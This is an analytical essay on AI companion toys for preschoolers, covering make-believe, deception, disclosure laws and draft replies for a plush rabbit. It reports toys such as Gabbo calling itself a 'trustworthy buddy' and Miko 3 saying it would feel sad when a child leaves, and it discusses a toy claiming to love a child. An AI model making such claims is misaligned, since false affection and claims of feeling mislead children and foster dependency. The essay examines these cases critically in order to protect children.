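The signs that Mallory and Roberts use for adults can also be applied to children, but the results are less clear. More than half of the children who watched the robot Robovie go into the closet thought this was wrong, whereas Roberts expects people to feel that little is at stake. But Robovie had just pleaded with them, and children also object when somebody drops a teddy on its head. What our four-year-old does with the fox at the end of the day would be better evidence than what she says about it. She is probably playing if she leaves it face down in the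 bath, but she may not be if she insists that it stay switched on so that it won't be lonely.

Children's answers about a robot can disagree with how they treat it. Kahn and colleagues compared preschoolers' play with AIBO, a Sony robot dog, and with a stuffed dog. Sharkey and Sharkey summarise the results in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). About a quarter of the children said that AIBO was alive in some sense and around two thirds said it had mental states, and their answers about the stuffed dog were very similar. Yet they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times, and they were more wary of the robot. Sharkey and Sharkey trust the behaviour more than the answers. That seems right, although some of the wariness may have been what any sensible child shows towards a strange object that moves by itself.

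The best argument for applying the make-believe view to children is that Walton modelled adult fiction on children's games, which children are experienced at playing. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves quote Harry Cayton, a writer on dementia care, who observed that a child will tell you the doll is sick and also tell you that she is playing. The view also explains why strong feeling doesn't prove that someone has mistaken fiction for reality. People shiver at films about snakes without believing that there is a snake in the cinema. Similarly, if the fox comforts the girl on Tuesday night, it doesn't follow that she takes it for a living animal.

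But the theory gives the toymaker only limited support. Walton distinguished games that people play for the sake of the story from games that they play to learn about the world. Saying that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites you to imagine a boot so that you can find the town. Mallory explains our use of talking assistants in the same way. We imagine asking Siri when the film starts because we want to know when it starts. On Wednesday the girl may be doing this with her fox, speaking to a character to learn a fact about a device. If so, Mallory's theory doesn't justify a false answer, just as it wouldn't justify Siri making up the time of the film.

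A game can be harmful even when everyone knows it is a game. Friend and Goffin find in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* that the make-believe view does not resolve the ethical worries about chatbots that imitate empathy, such as emotional dependency and exploitation. Roberts warns that a likeable character may talk people into false or unethical beliefs, and this can also happen to people who know the character is not alive.

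### The case that feigned affection deceives

Noel and Amanda Sharkey, at the University of Sheffield, were among the first to argue that a machine can deceive a child by seeming to care about her. Their 2010 article compares three kinds of toy. A child makes up a teddy bear's opinions herself, perhaps by having it whisper in her ear, so she controls the pretence. A puppet is outside her control, but when she is alone with it she soon finds that it does nothing. A robot keeps acting when no one else is in the room, and the Sharkeys think a child might then see the relationship as real.

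The fox fits the third description exactly. The girl can test whether a puppet is alive by waiting for the puppeteer to leave the room, but the same test would lead her to the wrong answer about the fox.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception doesn't require intent, so a toy can deceive people even if its maker never meant to fool anyone. The viceroy butterfly, which birds could safely eat, has the markings of the monarch, which they avoid, though evolution has no intentions. Some care homes give baby dolls to people with dementia, and some residents come to believe the doll is a real baby and give up their beds for it, though the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. Likewise, they argue, people who believe that a robot cares about them "are being deceived", whatever its designers intended.

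Other philosophers reject this. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whose view the Sharkeys discuss, hold that deception means creating false beliefs on purpose, and that in robotics it is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for his own ends. A narrow definition has some merit. If every false belief about a toy counted as deception, an ordinary teddy bear, which nobody wants to ban, would deceive a child who worries that it is cold.

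Sharkey and Sharkey can accept the teddy bear because they think deception is wrong only when it does harm. Their examples of acceptable deception are magic shows and Paro, a furry robot seal that can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. On this view, the dispute over the word "deception" matters less than it seemed to, and their argument has to rest on its weakest part, the evidence of harm. Robert Sparrow is stricter. He thinks the false belief is wrong in itself, because people have a duty to see the world as it is.

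For the youngest children, Sharkey and Sharkey point to the harm done to Romanian orphans who had grown up almost without human contact, and to Harry Harlow's baby monkeys, which had only wire or cloth "mothers". Neither is strong evidence about a child who has parents and talks to a fox character for a while before supper. Sharkey and Sharkey call these risks speculative, because no ethics committee would let a researcher leave babies with robots to see what went wrong. Bryson, a computer scientist who agreed with much of the 2010 article, replied that robots were unlikely to do children significant psychological damage. She added that advertising may deceive adults, or they may deceive themselves. The 2010 article contains a possible example. In online reviews that the Sharkeys could not authenticate, parents praised a Hello Kitty robot for keeping small children busy for hours, and one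 was pleased that her son hardly talked to her any more.

In November 2025, the American children's advocacy group Fairplay issued an advisory, *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, that applies the argument to toys now on sale. It accuses the toys of "pretending to be trustworthy companions" and reports that Gabbo tells children it is their "friendly, trustworthy buddy". It also cites a 2017 finding that 75% of children aged three to ten believed that Amazon's Alexa always told the truth, but that study was small and tested a different product. Fairplay also says that children can't tell the real from the manufactured until they are older, which is too sweeping given how early children can pretend.

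These objections do not answer the complaint about trust. The girl may be quite sure that her fox came from a factory and still believe it when it says it is trustworthy. Unlike the forest, which is part of a story, trustworthiness is a claim about how the product will behave, made in the character's voice to a child who cannot read the privacy policy.

Whether a machine might have feelings is a separate question, and the sources differ on it. Sharkey and Sharkey state flatly that robots cannot feel and will not for the foreseeable future. Fortune reports that Anthropic wants neither to exaggerate nor to dismiss the likelihood that Claude has moral status. This uncertainty doesn't justify a toy such as the fox telling a child it loves her, because even the developer of its model doesn't claim to know whether that is true. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger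 and Roberts, 2024) examines what people imagine an artificial companion is doing when they aren't looking at it. An adult can enjoy imagining that it waited for her, but the girl at nursery may worry that her toy is waiting for her now.

The question of intention also changes once a company has seen how its product is used. Voinea and colleagues argue that people are responsible for harm that a reasonably careful person would have foreseen and could have prevented. Goethe could do little about *The Sorrows of Young Werther* after 1774, when reports linked it to suicides among young men, but a chatbot's maker can read or analyse its conversations and change its behaviour the same week. A toymaker may be innocently surprised the first time a child asks in earnest whether the fox loves her and the fox says yes. If the company learns that this happens regularly and does nothing, even Sorell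 and Draper's narrow definition starts to apply, especially if the affection sells subscriptions.

### Puppets, costumes and Santa Claus

People who find this concern overwrought tend to point out that adults have always played characters for children. Herbert Clark had likened robots to characters in a play, and he later developed the idea with Kerstin Fischer. Stanford University's *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots* describes their argument that people take social robots as depictions, much like puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. The proposal is controversial, and dozens of researchers published comments on it. In one, Carroll (2023) objects that social robots run the character and the prop together, which can both delight and confuse people. It is fairly easy to tell a glove puppet's cloth from the puppeteer and the wolf, whereas the fox is a single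 object that both plays the character and depicts it.

A performer in a mouse costume at a theme park is a closer comparison. The performer never admits to being a person, and some young children surely believe the mouse is real. Most parents accept this because the meeting is short and a parent is holding the child's hand. Nothing the performer says in character needs to be true, because the parent is free to tell the truth. If the child screams, the performer can step back and the parent can tell her that there is somebody inside.

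Santa Claus is often the first comparison to come up, and the most awkward. Parents who write letters from Santa and eat his biscuits are trying to make a child believe something false. In Searle's terms, they are closer to the man who pretends to be someone else to get into the White House than to the man playing charades, at least until the child finds out and helps keep up the pretence for a younger brother. So if the Santa story is acceptable, it can't be because it is fiction. Its defenders have to say that parents may deceive a child in this way because they mean well, know the particular child and can stop when she is frightened or old enough to want the truth, but some parents reject even that argument.

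The comparison therefore cannot show that the fox is honest. At most it shows that people tolerate some false beliefs in children when a responsible adult is in charge, which raises the question of whether anyone is in charge of the fox. Supporters of AI toys can reasonably answer that parents are. Parents choose the fox, just as they choose whether to do Santa, and they can sit in on the game, explain that there is a computer inside, or put the toy away. On this view, it is patronising to assume that a talking fox is too much for parents who already handle the Tooth Fairy.

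Some families will manage it well. But parents who wrote all of Santa's lines haven't heard most of what the fox says, and may not know when it has talked with their child. Makers also sell these toys partly on the promise that a child can play with them while the adults do something else. Fairplay quotes an old rule that the best toys are 90% child and 10% toy. By that measure, a story led by the fox gives the child less of the control that made the teddy bear harmless.

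If the girl's grandfather were doing the fox's voice and she asked in play, "Are you real?", he would growl that of course he was, and tell her to watch out for the hunters. If her voice wobbled when she asked, he would put the fox down and answer as himself. His theory of fiction is no better than the software's, but he can see her face. He can also stop being the fox without it seeming odd to her, because she knew all along that he was holding it.

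### Four ways to ask a fox if it is real

A model can't see her face, but even a plain transcript preserves her wording, the subject of the last few exchanges and any reason she gives. The device may supply the time, and the software may keep a record of how she usually plays. A system that processes sound directly could also pick up a whisper or a sob. The table lists the cues that might be available on each day and the harm a mistake would do. Its entries are reasoned from an invented child's case, since none of the experiments described so far tested whether a model can tell a four-year-old's sincere questions from her playful ones.

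| When she asks | Signs the software could have | If it takes a sincere question for play | If it takes play for a sincere question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, in the game | "Let's pretend" a few minutes ago, talk of hunters just before, no "really" | She keeps a mistaken idea until she next asks. | The game stops, and the fox seems unwilling to play. |
| Tuesday, afraid | The hour, a mention of a dream, an unusually short question | She counts on a protector that can't protect her, and may not call her parents. | She loses a bedtime game. |
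| Wednesday, after the boy's remark | "Computer", another person's name, a request to settle who is right | She tells the boy that he is wrong, and later finds that the fox misled her. | Very little, because no game is under way. |
| Thursday, before the secret | "Can I tell you something?", "don't tell" | She gives a company's servers something she meant for a friend. | If it was a secret about buried treasure, the fox spoils it. |

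Signs like these can be combined. If a sign turns up k times as often in sincere questions as in playful ones, then

odds that she is sincere after the sign = k × odds before it

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in twenty questions in the middle of a game is sincere, which makes the odds 1 to 19. If the word "really" is four times as common in sincere questions as in pretend ones, hearing it raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If a remark such as "Sam says you're a computer" is twenty times as common, the odds become 20 to 19, slightly better than even. In the earlier calculation, ignoring a sincere need was nine times as bad as spoiling a game, so the toy had to leave its character whenever the chance of sincerity passed 10%. Monday's plain question, at 5%, is below that threshold, but adding "really" puts it above. A true answer can therefore be the better choice even when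 the model isn't confident that the child is serious.

The rule can also fail. Children often say "really" inside games, as in "Are you really the king of the foxes?" Several signs may come from one cause, so a model that multiplied them all together would count the same evidence more than once and produce a far too confident estimate. Speech recognition could also turn "Sam" into "some" and lose the best clue.

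Part of the difficulty goes away if the reply is true whether she was playing or really asking. The fox could say that it is a toy fox with a computer for talking, and that in the game it has the fastest paws in the forest. This answers a sincere question and still lets a playing child carry on with the game. But it interrupts Monday's game under the kitchen table by mentioning a computer, and a child who has just said "let's pretend" might reasonably be cross.

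Tuesday's question is harder because it's unclear what she is asking. She may want to know whether the fox can keep the monsters away. She may also have begun to wonder about the fox itself, and whether it is awake beside her in the dark. "Yes, I'm real, and I'm watching over you" would soothe her if she is worried about monsters, but frighten her if she is worried about the fox. A true answer can still comfort her, since children take comfort from blankets without thinking that they are alive. She most needs a parent, and a fox that claims to be on guard gives her a reason not to call one.

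On Wednesday the evidence of sincerity is about as strong as it can be, so the fox has little excuse for a denial. A denial would also make it less useful as a teacher, because four-year-olds tend to trust an informant less once they catch it in an error, and the boy at nursery will point this one out.

Thursday is the only day when a true answer, badly given, could do serious harm. If the secret is that somebody is hurting her, a sudden speech about recordings might silence her, but if the fox doesn't say who can hear, she speaks under a false impression. Sharkey and Sharkey raised this problem in 2010, observing that a child may expect an adult to pass on what she says, but may tell a friend, or a robot friend, something she believes is confidential. If the secret is about her parents, giving them the transcript could be wrong. The grandfather would find this conversation difficult too,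 but he would not have let her think she was talking to a fox. She needs to know before she begins that other people may hear what she tells the fox, because she cannot take the secret back.

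## How to tell a child what the character is

Disclosure means telling the user that the speaker is an AI and what follows from that. For a small child, what follows matters more. She may never have heard the word "AI", but she can probably understand that Clover, her plush rabbit, won't be lonely in the cupboard, and that her mother can read what she tells it. A paragraph in the manual won't help her when she is about to tell Clover a secret, and a reminder after three hours of play comes too late.

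### Four methods

| Method | What a four-year-old hears | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to parents | Nothing, unless an adult explains it | A parent reads it and puts it into a child's words. | The parent skips it or never passes it on. |
| Timed reminder | A set sentence, such as one saying that Clover is not human | She knows the words and is still playing when the sentence comes. | She has already stopped, or takes it as something odd the rabbit said. |
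| Answer when asked | A reply to her own question | She thinks to ask, and the model can tell that she means it. | A child who is sure that Clover loves her never asks. |
| Continuous cues | The rabbit's voice for play and a narrator's voice for messages about the device | She learns what each voice is for. | She decides that a second person lives in the rabbit. |

Only the notice to parents has room for complicated facts, such as which company stores the recordings. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry advises parents to explain that AI companions are tools and not real friends, though it would prefer that parents consider keeping children off them altogether. Parents can follow either piece of advice only if they know about the conversations. In the Australian survey of older children, fewer than half of the parents whose child used a companion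 knew about them.

Timed reminders depend on long sessions. A child who plays with Clover for 20 minutes a day reaches three hours after nine days, but a three-hour timer that counts only continuous use never goes off. Reminders that depend on a child's questions can also fail to appear. Most children in the summer workshop never asked their toys about feelings or friendship, so a toy that waited for the question would have told them nothing about either.

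The case for a narrator's voice is mostly an inference from the play signals that mothers give toddlers. A narrator's voice would also keep a plush rabbit's battery warnings and safety messages from sounding like the rabbit. A chime or a coloured light alone is riskier. In the Princess Alice experiment, children under seven did not take flickering lights as a message, so someone would have to teach them what the light meant.

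### What the law requires

| Law | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Tell known minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours. | In force since 1 January 2026, but a later law deletes these duties |
| California, SB 1119 | Give children periodic notices in suitable language, and take reasonable measures against claims of emotion. | Signed on 10 September 2026; these duties start on 1 July 2027 |
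| California, SB 867 | Do not make or sell toys with companion chatbots for under-16s. | Signed on 10 September 2026; reported to start on 1 January 2027 |
| New York, General Business Law § 1702 | Tell all users that they are not communicating with a human. | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

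The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator who knows that a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. The operator must also remind the user at least every three hours of continuing conversation that they should take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human".

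That reminder is about to disappear from the statute. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the replacement law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) explains that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the law sets no separate date for deleting the old ones. Most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed. If the deletion does too, operators will have no specific duty under SB 243 or its replacement to remind minors in the first half of 2027.

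The replacement fits young children better. Operators must give the notice in language and a format that suit a child, and repeat it periodically in long conversations. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". This would cover Miko 3 telling a tester that it would feel very sad. Operators must also try to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks or claiming a special understanding of the child.

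But "child" here means anyone under 18, and the operator chooses the words. The law also has no explicit exception for pretence. If Clover the rabbit is hiding from hunters in a game and whispers that she is scared, it is unclear whether the chatbot is claiming to have emotions. A court could reasonably treat this as a line in a story, but a cautious company might remove all frightened characters from its stories.

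By default, operators must also switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. That may limit attachment, but Clover would forget the sister a child invented for her yesterday. The operator might be able to avoid this by counting the sister as a user preference, which the law lets it keep. Another default limits a session to one hour, so a reminder timed for three hours would never play.

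For an AI plush rabbit, California's ban matters more than how the toy describes itself to a child. SB 867 prohibits making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that the ban starts on 1 January 2027. The Assembly voted for the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026). The bill's author gives sexual content, advice on finding knives, addictive features and privacy as reasons for it, but not what toys tell children about themselves (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*).

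The ban doesn't remove toys that children already own, and it doesn't cover a rabbit that exists only in an app. It might also not cover a toy that forgets every conversation, since the definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship.

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), applies to users of every age. The operator must state, aloud or in writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of a conversation, where it need not be repeated more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. A child who plays for ten minutes therefore gets the notice, but if it is in writing and she can't read, it doesn't inform her. A separate New York State Senate bill would have added that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". That would tell a child with a toy rabbit more, but the enacted rule doesn't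 include it.

New York legislators went further in June 2026. Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) describes a bill on harmful chatbot features for minors that had passed both chambers but still needed the governor's signature. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* also reports a five-year moratorium on AI toys and calls it enacted, although passing both chambers does not by itself make a bill law.

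The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several deadlines in the AI Act shortly before Article 50 began to apply. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the core transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026). These duties cover older products as well as new ones.

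### Obvious to whom?

Article 50 does not require a provider to tell people they are interacting with an AI if that would be obvious, in the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". If that person is the father who bought Clover in a box marked "AI", the maker does not have to tell his daughter that Clover is an AI.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the test is instead what would be obvious to an average member of the target audience, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Covington, another law firm, says the test also depends on whether children may be part of that audience and how much its members know about AI. The final version is largely the same, according to the compliance company TrustArc. In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, dated 20 July 2026, the Commission approved the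 content but said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.

On this reading, the maker of a toy for ages three and up has to ask what is obvious to a preschooler. She can see that Clover isn't an animal, but it isn't obvious to her that software composes the answers, so the exception should not apply. The maker must then inform her, and the sentence "You are interacting with an AI system" would not do that. The law seems to require that somebody tell her, without defining what counts as telling a four-year-old.

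California's general duty to disclose, which SB 1119 leaves in place for users of all ages, has a different gap. It applies only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test and suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway. Hardly any adult would mistake a plush rabbit for a human. A child might instead think that Clover is alive, which the test does not clearly cover, or that a lady somewhere is talking through her.

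### What reminders do to adults

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gave the usual argument for reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts "developing feelings and emotional attachment". If he is right, the reminder has to work on people who already know they are talking to an AI.

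Telling people that they are talking to a machine can have a large effect if they did not already know. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%, and customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. This is strong evidence about trust, but these customers would otherwise have thought the caller was a person, and users of companion apps generally don't think that about their companions.

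Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) studied a question closer to attachment. They told some of their 98 participants that they were chatting with a chatbot and the others that they were chatting with a person, but a person wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings had equivalent emotional and relational benefits whether participants believed they were confiding in a machine or a person.

A standing disclaimer may not stop a dangerous attachment either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the toy ban cites Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in 2024 that the app displayed a message above the chats saying that everything the characters said was made up. The case shows that a boy could see the message every day and still become attached, though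 one death can't show what effect reminders have on average.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that mandatory reminders could do harm. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she feels alone may feel more alone if it reminds her during a painful conversation that she isn't talking to a person. They are reasoning about how vulnerable users might react and did not measure the harm in an experiment. Their argument is still a good reason to explain early that the character isn't human, and to avoid timed reminders that could appear when someone is upset.

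### What children made of a robot that explained itself

The closest experiments with children used robots. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) let 144 children aged eight and nine meet Nao, a small humanoid robot. Some of the children learned that it lacked human psychological capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness. Compared with the others, these children saw the robot as less alive and less human-like and trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it.

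In a later experiment, van Straten and colleagues (2022) tested a different explanation on 168 children aged seven to ten. Some could see that a person was operating the robot, and these children thought it less autonomous and less human-like, but no less alive. Their trust in the robot and their closeness to it did not change.

The results suggest that telling a child that a robot has no feelings changes more than showing her how it works, but this evidence is weak because the two explanations were tested in separate experiments. Sherry Turkle and colleagues saw something similar in 2001, in a study with no comparison group. They introduced children aged 5 to 13 to the robots Kismet and Cog, and one of Cog's designers showed the children how Cog worked. Many still treated it as a creature they could have a relationship with.

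None of the controlled experiments included a child under seven, and each child met the robot only once. None tested a timed reminder, a toy that runs on a language model or a friendship of several months. The evidence is therefore indirect for a four-year-old with Clover. Children still felt close to the robot when they were told what it was, which is mildly encouraging for a maker who fears that honesty will ruin the toy but should disappoint anyone who expects a disclaimer to prevent attachment.

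The fall in trust could help or hurt. A child who trusts Clover less about the moon may check with her father, but she still needs to trust Clover enough to believe it when it tells her to fetch him.

### Designing the character

A maker can start with a short list of facts that never change, and let Clover give them in her own voice:

- I'm a toy. I'm not alive, and I'm not a person.
- A computer makes up what I say.
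- I don't have feelings like yours, and I don't miss you when you're away.
- I can hear you when my light is on.
- Your grown-up can read what you tell me.
- Sometimes I get things wrong.

Clover says these things herself to keep the character coherent. If a narrator says that Clover has no feelings and Clover says that she is sad, the child has to choose which to believe. If Clover has always known that she is a toy, she can say so without breaking character. The third fact adapts the reply that Jenny Gibson of the Cambridge study suggested. The facts about hearing and reading have to match the device, so a toy that listens whenever it is on would need a different sentence.

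These lines should be recordings, with the software choosing which one to play. With only six sentences, a maker can check every one, as Mattel could check Hello Barbie's script, and the recordings stay the same even if the model's persona drifts or the software stops sending the persona. The software can still choose the wrong line or miss the question. A parent and child could listen to all six on the first day, so the parent can explain the odd parts. After that, Clover could say the first line the first time the child switches her on each day, which should also give the notice that New York requires.

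Clover also signals when she is pretending. She says "let's pretend" when a game begins and "the game is finished" when it ends, and she says "in our game" if a question comes close to the line between the game and real life. Her fear of the hunters is part of the story, so she can be as frightened as the story needs. Repeating the label in every sentence would interrupt the game, just as a father would interrupt a pretend tea party by stopping after each sip to explain that the cup is empty. Most children start pretending before they are two, so it is reasonable to expect a four-year-old to follow these phrases, although hearing "let's pretend" from a toy may not work as well as seeing from a parent's face that it's a game.

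Refusals need their own fixed wording. When Charlotte told Gabbo that she loved it, it replied with a message about "guidelines". A better refusal tells the child that Clover can't talk about this, and that the child has done nothing wrong and can ask a grown-up. This wording should replace any message the safety filter would otherwise play.

Clover has to hand over to an adult when a child is hurt, in danger or very upset. Shah and Murphy-Reuter recommend building in cues that send a child to a trusted adult, even for something as ordinary as a flat battery. Using the narrator's voice for these cues helps show that they are not part of the game. The toy should also alert the parent's phone, since a three-year-old may not go to an adult when told to.

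Under SB 1119, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify the parent, if the accounts are linked, or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Lecher describes this as a duty to alert parents, but the text allows the crisis line instead. A four-year-old can't use a crisis line, so only notifying the parent makes sense for her. The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying her parent, and the duty does not apply if doing so risks serious harm to her. Software can't judge that risk reliably from one sentence, so a maker would need a trained person to review such cases quickly.

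### Sample replies

The replies below are drafts. The last column gives the support for each one, most of which is thin.

| Situation | Reply | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The child offers an imaginary present. | "A pretend present! Is it big or tiny?" | Gabbo's literal refusal ended Evie's game. This is one recorded case. |
| In a game, she asks whether Clover is a real rabbit. | "In our game I'm the fastest rabbit in the wood!" | Preschoolers can keep different fictional worlds apart. Nobody in those studies was talking to a toy. |
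| She asks in earnest whether Clover is alive. | "No. I'm a toy. I'm not alive, and a computer makes up what I say." | Similar information made a robot seem less alive to children of eight and nine. |
| She says that she loves Clover. | "That's a kind thing to say. I'm a toy, so I don't have feelings like yours. Shall we do a rhyme?" | Closeness did not fall in the same experiment. Gibson wants tests with families first. |
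| She says that she is sad. | "Did you say you're sad? A grown-up can give you a hug. Let's find one." | Gabbo reportedly heard "I'm sad" as "you're sad", so Clover checks. |
| She wants to stop. | "Bye-bye! The game is finished." | Miko 3 told testers it would be sad. California's new law targets chatbots that discourage breaks. |
| She asks about something the toy may not discuss. | "I can't talk about that one. You didn't do anything wrong. You can ask a grown-up." | The Cambridge report criticised a refusal that had no child-friendly words or reason. |
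| She is about to tell a secret. | "Wait a moment. I can't keep secrets, because your grown-up can read what you tell me. If somebody is hurting you, tell a grown-up you trust, like your teacher." | Several toys provide transcripts. No experiment described here tested such a warning. |
| The battery is low. | Narrator: "Message for a grown-up. The battery is low." | A five-year-old went looking for a charger alone. |

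The reply to "I love you" is the one most likely to go wrong, because the child may hear it as a rejection. Clover could thank her and go on to the rhyme, which would avoid a false statement and spare her feelings that evening. But if Clover does this every time, the child may go on believing that her love is returned. It seems better for Clover to have said the sentence about feelings many times before, on ordinary mornings, so that the child already knows it when she declares her love.

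The warning about secrets could stop a child from telling anyone, so it names a teacher the child can tell. The maker could instead stop keeping transcripts and change the sentence, but then no adult would find out from the toy. Child protection specialists should choose the wording, because I would not expect a software company to get it right alone.

### Testing the toy

Published benchmarks can help with the first round of testing, which needs no children. Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) built *MinorBench* to test whether models refuse unsuitable requests from children. They tested six models under different system prompts and found large differences in how safely the models behaved. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 adversarial prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,283 prompts, also covers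 children under seven, and includes risks such as emotional dependency.

These benchmarks test only the model, not the toy's microphone or safety filter. They also concentrate on harmful content and behaviour, so a model could score well on refusals and still turn down every imaginary present a child offers. The maker needs a second set of tests that plays recordings of children's speech, made with their parents' permission, to the finished toy. These tests should cover each of the six facts in many wordings, at the start of play, after a long game and after the toy has been in sleep mode. Half of the questions should be part of a game, so that the tests also catch the toy breaking character needlessly.

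A clean result means less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

A character could give no false answers in 300 trials and still have a failure rate of about 1%. If 10,000 children each asked Clover once a week whether she was alive, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 false answers a week. The maker would learn even less from repeating one question 300 times, because the trials would not be independent.

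Only children can show whether the words work. A fair experiment would give four- and five-year-olds the same rabbit in three versions: one with a notice to parents only, one with a timed "not human" reminder, and one with the six facts and the narrator. Suppose that 40% of children understand a fact in one version and 65% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need

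n = 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.25² ≈ 59

children in each group, or 177 altogether.

The questions should be about what to do, since "Is Clover real?" has too many meanings. For example, will Clover be lonely if she spends the night in the cupboard? If you whisper something to her, can Mummy find out? If a boy in a picture has hurt his knee, should he tell his rabbit or his teacher? Children should be able to answer "not sure", as they could in Sharon and Woolley's study, and should answer the same questions about an ordinary stuffed rabbit. The researchers should record whether a disclosure upset anyone and whether the game continued afterwards, then ask again some weeks later. At the end, every family should get the full explanation, including those whose rabbit gave no explanation.

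SB 1119 will require operators who admit children to test their interfaces with children and parents by 1 January 2028, but only to check that people can find and use the safety features. A child could pass that test and still think that Clover the rabbit misses her. If she wants to leave a light on for Clover, the researcher should adapt Severson's question about the robot dinosaur and ask whether she has to pretend that Clover minds the dark.
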